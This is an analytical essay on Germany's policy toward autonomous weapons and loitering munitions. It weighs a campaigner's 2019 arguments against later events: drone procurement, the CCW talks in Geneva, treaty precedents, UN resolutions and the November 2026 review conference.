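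This history gives the causal claim little support. Companies were already presenting the Wingman and the remote carriers when the armed Heron TP had barely entered service, so experience with it can hardly have led to them. The German armed forces had also wanted automatic target recognition about fifteen years before Germany decided to arm a drone. Sauer writes that they stopped work on a loitering munition called Taifun in 2007, partly because the technology of the time could not make it recognise and attack targets automatically.

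There is better evidence for a political effect. In February 2024 an opposition party asked whether the government planned a broad public debate about loitering munitions, as it had held about armed drones. The government replied in *Loitering Munition für die Bundeswehr* that, after the debate on armed drones, it did not plan another. The earlier debate, in which critics had warned about autonomy, had become a reason not to discuss a weapon closer to autonomy. But the government also argued separately that the munition is comparable to weapons the Bundeswehr had used for years, because an operator continuously controls it, so the government might well have refused a debate anyway.

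### Jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine better explains the move towards autonomy. Small drones there cause up to 70 percent of deaths and injuries, according to figures that Christoph Marischka cites in a 2025 article for IMI. Near the front, both sides can easily jam the radio link between a drone and its operator. Marischka writes that they therefore increasingly use drones that identify and attack targets themselves.

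Whether a person or the drone selects the target can depend on when the link to the operator fails. If the operator has already chosen a tank and the signal breaks up in the last few hundred metres, software that keeps the drone on course finishes an attack that a person decided on, although nobody can stop it any more. If the link fails earlier and the drone then searches for a tank by itself, it has become an autonomous weapon system. Both functions could use the same camera and much of the same software, so the technical step from one to the other is small.

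Marischka does not say how common drones of the second type are. But the pressure he describes comes from jamming and would exist even if Germany had never armed the Heron TP. It would also affect a government that sincerely wants human control.

### Germany buys loitering munitions

According to Marischka, the decision to buy loitering munitions on a large scale came in early April 2025, during coalition negotiations, and the makers were kept secret. On 25 February 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee approved the first contracts, worth 536 million euros, with the start-ups Helsing and Stark Defence. AFP's *German MPs approve military drones deal with start-ups Stark, Helsing* (2026) reported that the German military would receive attack drones for the first time. Tobias Pflüger complained in IMI's magazine that there was hardly any political debate about this break with the past, only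 about whether the drones worked. Pflüger (2026) put the planned total at 4.3 billion euros.

The Bundestag's budget committee capped each contract at one billion euros and required new parliamentary approval for anything beyond that, according to Table.Media's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026). Rheinmetall was to receive the same terms for a third munition. By September the Bundeswehr was buying from three manufacturers and expected deliveries to start soon, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Kamikaze-Drohnen für Bundeswehr* (2026) reported. The cap and the approval requirement give parliament a say over the money and the number of drones, but they do not regulate the software.

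The rule on human control comes from the government's 2024 answer, which defines a loitering munition as a guided missile that searches for targets on the ground and attacks after an operator releases it. The government accepts "autonomous functions under human control" but rejects fully autonomous weapons. Defense News' *Once reluctant, Germany goes big on one-way attack drones* (2026) reports that the munition flies to an area, stays above it and automatically proposes targets to operators at a safe distance. Software thus does much of the searching and a person approves the result, whereas the crew of a Heron TP, the armed drone that Germany had debated for eight years, studies the video and finds the target itself. This makes these munitions considerably closer to autonomous weapon systems than the Heron TP, although they do not count as such under the government's rule.

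The government's promise of continuous control also depends on a working radio link. In *Why does my rambling from yesterday bother me?*, the campaign group Aktion Freiheit statt Angst relays reports that jamming near the Ukrainian front had cut the connection between Helsing drones and their operators. These reports are second-hand, but they describe a problem one would expect. Large numbers of munitions also make control harder. According to a caption in hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition* (2026), the Bundeswehr apparently expects at least 25 percent of its munitions to hit under combat conditions. At that rate it would need about four munitions for each hit, and operators would have to approve many more attacks than the number of targets destroyed.

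Marischka points out that a manufacturer can add autonomy through a software update while a drone is in a depot. He thought it unclear whether the Bundeswehr had already bought autonomous weapons, and he presents no evidence that it had. The doctrine Sauer wanted could specify what an update may change. But Wilhelmine Stenglin reported in *KI im Militär* that the Bundeswehr still had no strategy for using artificial intelligence after the decision to buy, and that the ministry had announced a concept for the autumn.

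### After the joint fighter

In June 2026, Chancellor Friedrich Merz announced the end of the joint FCAS fighter. Archambault blames a lack of political direction. Dassault and Airbus could not agree on who would lead, and the governments never agreed on requirements, since France wanted a fighter that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier. The fighter was not cancelled because of objections to autonomy, so its end is not a success for Pletsch's campaign.

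It does confirm his 2024 conclusion that the companies were preparing for the project to fail. In the same month, Airbus (2026) presented the U760 Ravenstorm, a combat drone that would fly alongside fighter pilots, attack targets in the air and on the ground, and conduct electronic warfare. Airbus had planned the same role for the Wingman. A critic who had opposed autonomy only as part of FCAS would have had no project left to oppose, even though development of the drones continued.

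The weaker claim, that the same firms work on both remotely flown and autonomous systems, is well supported. Airbus adapted the Heron TP for Germany and provides maintenance and data services for it, as the company explains in *Partnering for mission-ready performance*. It also leads the Eurodrone and led the work on FCAS's remote carriers and shared data network. Helsing, Airbus's partner for the Wingman's software, now sells loitering munitions to the Bundeswehr. This overlap does not make autonomy inevitable, because the Bundestag can buy a remotely flown drone from Airbus and refuse an autonomous one.

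The order in which Pletsch presented the projects in 2020 has held up less well. The Eurodrone's first delivery to Germany slipped from 2028 to April 2030, according to a 2024 parliamentary question to the German government, and France is reviewing whether to stay in the programme. Loitering munitions, which do not appear on his slides, will probably reach German troops years before the Eurodrone, and their software already proposes targets.

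## A binding ban or a political declaration

Pletsch wants a treaty against developing, producing and using weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, and he wants Germany to lead the states that negotiate it. In March 2019 he thought Germany could achieve this in the United Nations talks in Geneva, held under the CCW. By October he had concluded that the United States and Russia would block any treaty there, since the CCW decides by consensus, and that Germany should leave the talks behind and work with willing partners. His press statement and his article from that year do not explain how anyone would verify such a treaty.

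### The Franco-German declaration

In early 2019, 28 states were calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Germany was not among them, and Foreign Minister Heiko Maas defended Germany's position. He announced that Germany and France would instead seek a political declaration, in which states would renounce such weapons without legally binding themselves. Maas called it a first step that could bring in governments opposed to a ban, such as those of the United States, Britain, South Korea, Turkey, Israel and Australia.

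In DFG-VK's press release of March 2019, Pletsch answered that non-binding declarations would lead to nothing and that the first step "threatens to be the last". He thought the German position might even be counterproductive. He did not say why, but a government that opposes a treaty can sign a declaration, point to it when campaigners complain, and never take the second step.

The history of cluster munitions suggests that whether a political declaration helps bring about a ban depends on what it contains. The Oslo process, which Pletsch cites as a precedent, began with a non-binding declaration. In February 2007, 46 states committed themselves to concluding a binding treaty by the end of 2008, and they met that deadline. They could commit to a deadline and a binding treaty because they were not waiting for the treaty's opponents. Maas wanted to attract opponents of a ban, so his declaration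 could hardly have included either commitment. Pletsch's objection is sound against Maas's plan but too sweeping if applied to declarations in general.

By October 2019 he had the impression that Germany was no longer pursuing the plan with much energy, which he welcomed. That year the CCW states adopted eleven guiding principles, which were even weaker than the plan. Menninger and Çetin report that the Alliance for Multilateralism, a network launched by France and Germany, turned them into a declaration of its own. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and people remain responsible for the decision to use a weapon, but states do not have to renounce any weapon.

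### Geneva in August 2019

Pletsch's article for IMI gives a first-hand account of the August session, though by a campaigner who wanted a different result. The experts had only seven days of formal meetings in 2019 because Russia had pushed for a short schedule the year before, so they also met informally to get through the work. Informal meetings have no interpreters, and small states often cannot spare the people or the money to attend them. In August the delegates had to agree on the chair's final report, and they argued at length about single words and punctuation.

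The United States said it would not support a report that referred explicitly to human control, so the references were removed. Russia tried to limit future meetings to 20 days over the next two years, while most delegations wanted 30 and some offered 25 as a compromise. The delegates left the number in square brackets for the member states to decide. For Pletsch, the Russian delegation reached its low point when it declared that autonomy was not a central characteristic of autonomous weapon systems.

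The descriptive part of the report still mentioned a legally binding instrument. The recommendations, which matter more because the member states act on them, only proposed gathering more input from legal, technical and military experts to clarify "aspects of a normative and operational framework". An Austrian delegate had compared the CCW to a tent that the states were trying to put up. Pletsch wrote that they had tried to fit everyone in and made the tent so large that they were getting lost in it.

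He criticized Germany most harshly. In September 2018 Maas had asked the UN General Assembly to support "our initiative" for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before it was too late, though German diplomats in Geneva preferred the non-binding declaration at the time. Pletsch writes that in August 2019 Germany made few substantive contributions and wanted to keep a passage he considered full of techno-optimism. Afterwards Susanne Baumann, the Foreign Office's disarmament commissioner, welcomed the "strong" result and called for a comprehensive "normative framework", a term Pletsch dismissed as an empty formula that can mean everything or nothing. He suspected that Germany was cautious partly because it planned a new combat aircraft.

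He left out the best argument for Baumann's satisfaction, which is that the session added the eleventh guiding principle. Under this principle, the interaction between humans and machines should ensure that armed forces use such weapons lawfully. The United States accepted it in place of the wording on control, but it is a weak substitute because it does not specify what the human has to decide.

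Pletsch concluded that either Germany meant its promise of a ban and had to admit that the CCW would not deliver one, or it was not serious and enjoyed talking without having to act. But a government could also want a ban and believe that one without the United States and Russia would be worth little. Whether that belief is right depends partly on how well earlier treaties have worked without those countries.

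### Lasers, landmines and cluster munitions

Of the three precedents in Pletsch's article, only the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers was negotiated within the CCW. He reports that it is considered a success. The United States, Russia and China have all joined it, and there is no confirmed case of an army using such a weapon in war. But they gave up little by joining, because the protocol prohibits only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, which no army depended on. It still allows rangefinders and other military lasers. Autonomy can improve almost any weapon, and armies already rely on it against incoming missiles, so a ban on autonomous weapons would require them to give up far more.

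Pletsch's models for leaving the CCW are the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. They show that willing states can move fast. The cluster munition treaty was ready for signature about a year after Norway started the process, and 106 states had ratified it by the time he wrote. He was asking Germany to repeat the role it had played on landmines, where it helped lead the effort.

Members have largely complied with both treaties. They have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled anti-personnel mines and all the cluster munitions they had declared. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Russia has used both weapons in Ukraine. The United States supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions from 2023 and decided in 2024 to send anti-personnel mines, although Ukraine belonged to the mine treaty.

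Both treaties have since lost members. Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025. That year Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland also gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. They want to be able to use mines against a Russian invasion. Ukraine declared that it was suspending the mine treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

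The withdrawals from the mine treaty are good evidence for the sceptics. A state may give up a weapon while it feels safe and want it back when a neighbour that never gave it up becomes threatening. Menninger and Çetin also list Estonia and Poland, which both left the mine treaty, among the ten states that oppose a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. But all five countries that left the mine treaty border Russia, and about 160 states remain in it.

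A bigger problem for Pletsch's comparison is verification. A state can count its mines and blow them up in front of observers, but the forbidden part of an autonomous weapon may be software, which inspectors cannot see from outside and a manufacturer can change with an update. The good record of the mine treaty's members is therefore weak evidence of how well states would comply with a treaty on autonomy.

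### The case for keeping the military powers involved

Reto Wollenmann, who advises the Swiss foreign ministry on AI and international security, defended the CCW in WOZ's *Killerroboter* (2026). He said it was one of the last forums on humanitarian law in which the United States, China and Russia still work together, and that this cooperation was valuable in itself. These countries also build many of the weapons a treaty would cover. A treaty without them would mostly bind governments that were less likely to build such weapons.

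Such powers find it easier to sign a declaration. In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which recommends precautions such as legal reviews, testing and training but prohibits nothing. More than fifty states, including Germany, have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. Maas was right that a declaration could include the United States. But Pletsch had feared that a first step like this would not lead to binding rules, and three years later the United States was still resisting them in Geneva.

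Menninger and Çetin want Germany to adopt a national policy on autonomous weapons with clear legal and ethical standards. Germany could require a person to approve every attack by the munitions it buys, and no veto in Geneva could prevent this. The Bundestag could also examine the software of the Bundeswehr's weapons more easily than foreign inspectors could. But a later government could drop the rule, and would probably want to if an opponent's drones no longer needed operators. Pletsch's arguments are compatible with national rules, and in 2024 he complained that Germany had no substantive position on autonomy.

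The UN General Assembly offers another way around the veto, which his 2019 article does not mention. It can start treaty negotiations by majority, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Menninger and Çetin report that Mexico regards the Assembly as the most important forum for the subject. Almost every country has a seat there, including those that cannot afford to follow the talks in Geneva. Getting the main powers to join would still be a problem, since no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban, and neither has Germany.

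### Votes in New York and a text in Geneva

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, with 152 votes in favour, 4 against and 11 abstentions. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments. A second resolution, in December 2024, set up consultations in New York and passed by 166 votes to 3. In November 2025, the Assembly's First Committee approved a third by 156 votes to 5. The United States, which had supported the first resolution, voted against this one, as did Russia. The votes show broad support for dealing with the subject, but none of the resolutions opened treaty negotiations.

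On 4 September 2026, the experts in Geneva adopted by consensus a report containing elements of a possible agreement, including a description of an autonomous weapon system. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the description covers a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as a result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". It does not require the weapon to learn or to have self-awareness. On this point, the description is much closer to Pletsch's position than to the definition Germany had once submitted.

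The word "capable" could make the description very broad. The legal scholar Aurel Sari, who wrote the analysis, points out that sensors and software in a military network might count as parts of an autonomous weapon just because they could contribute to an attack. If one of the munitions Germany is buying had a mode for attacking without an operator, it might also fit the description, even if the Bundeswehr never switched that mode on. Any rules based on the description would then apply to the munition, though fitting the description would not make it illegal.

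To reach consensus, the experts gave up other parts of the text. Rohrbach (2026), in *Maschine am Abzug*, reports that American and Russian delegates attacked wording that had seemed settled for years. The text lost its references to ethical standards and human rights, as well as a requirement that a person check AI-generated targets. That requirement would have been relevant to Lavender, where Israeli soldiers reportedly spent only 20 seconds on each person. The delegates also weakened or removed passages on applying existing law, such as when a weapon needs a new legal review after a software update. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch nevertheless judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

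Many governments had reached the same view of earlier versions. By early September, 76 states, 70 of them CCW members, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By the same count, 130 states favoured a binding instrument in general. Some of the 76 are not among the 130 because they have not yet said they want the result to be binding.

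### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's members meet every five years to review the convention, and their conference of 16 to 21 November 2026 had to decide what would follow the experts' report. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. Peru, which chaired the responsible committee, suggested drafting a new protocol by 2028.

At the opening, Russia demanded a change to the rules of procedure to stop observers such as the European Union from speaking. The delegates therefore discussed autonomous weapons in informal sessions that excluded the public, WOZ reports. Pletsch had described similar effects of Russian procedural demands seven years earlier. At a reception on the first evening, Wollenmann showed other diplomats a compromise on his phone under which states would open the way to negotiations now and decide later whether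 the agreement would be legally or only politically binding.

The result resembles his compromise. ABC News reports in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but said one could see the glass as half full or half empty. The campaign that Pletsch had represented, now called Stop Killer Robots, complained of a "watered-down mandate". Stanciuc (2026) writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

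The wording has advanced somewhat since 2023, when the mandate asked the experts only for "elements of an instrument". The states now want to work out the instrument itself, but they still have to do so by consensus. In 2028, after two more years of work, any member can therefore reject the text or insist that it be non-binding, so the outcome could be another political declaration.

The United States and China may have reached an even less formal understanding, though only an American account of it is known. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, as Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). No written statement released after the talks included this. An earlier understanding between Presidents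 Biden and Xi, from November 2024, did appear in a written statement but covered only human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The newer one would include two powers that have stayed out of the mine and cluster munition treaties, as supporters of softer agreements hope. But without a text, nobody can tell what counts as involvement, and even an officer who approves a name on Lavender's list after 20 seconds could count as involved.

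### Germany's position and Pletsch's judgements of 2019

Germany's position has become clearer since Pletsch's visit to Geneva. In 2019 it was not among the 28 states demanding a ban. In its 2024 submission to the UN, it supported banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* reports that in September 2025 Germany joined France and 40 other states in declaring the experts' draft ready for negotiation. Menninger and Çetin also count Germany among the supporters of a binding instrument.

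Germany has still not taken the lead that Pletsch asked for. The 2025 statement called for talks on "an instrument" within the CCW, without saying it should be binding, and Germany was not among the seven states that proposed negotiations before the review conference. Menninger and Çetin criticise Germany for calling the CCW the most suitable forum in 2024 and for staying away from regional conferences in the Philippines, Trinidad and Tobago, and Sierra Leone. Çetin works for DFG-VK, so their criticism does not independently confirm Pletsch's view, but the absences are easy to check.

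Germany did help lead one negotiation, with Namibia, on the UN's Pact for the Future in 2024. The first draft called on states to urgently create a binding instrument. The final version only asked them to urgently continue their discussions, and left the legal form open. This suggests that German leadership achieves little where every government has to agree, which supports Pletsch's advice to negotiate elsewhere.

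Germany's interest in the technology has also grown. In their 2025 coalition agreement, CDU, CSU and SPD list artificial intelligence and uncrewed systems, including ones capable of combat, among the technologies they want to promote for the Bundeswehr. This is compatible with supporting a treaty, but it gives the government more reason to care about what the treaty would prohibit.

Pletsch judged that the United States and Russia would prevent a binding treaty in the CCW, and he has been right for seven years. His charge that Germany held back was fair in 2019 but is now only partly true, since Germany supports negotiations but leaves the initiative to others. He was wrong in March 2019 that Germany had the chance to secure a binding ban in the UN talks, and he gave the reason himself in an article that October. His main proposal, a treaty that willing states negotiate outside the CCW, has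 not been tried. The 130 states in favour of binding rules are more than enough to start negotiating one, but many of them, including Germany, have so far preferred to wait for a consensus in Geneva.
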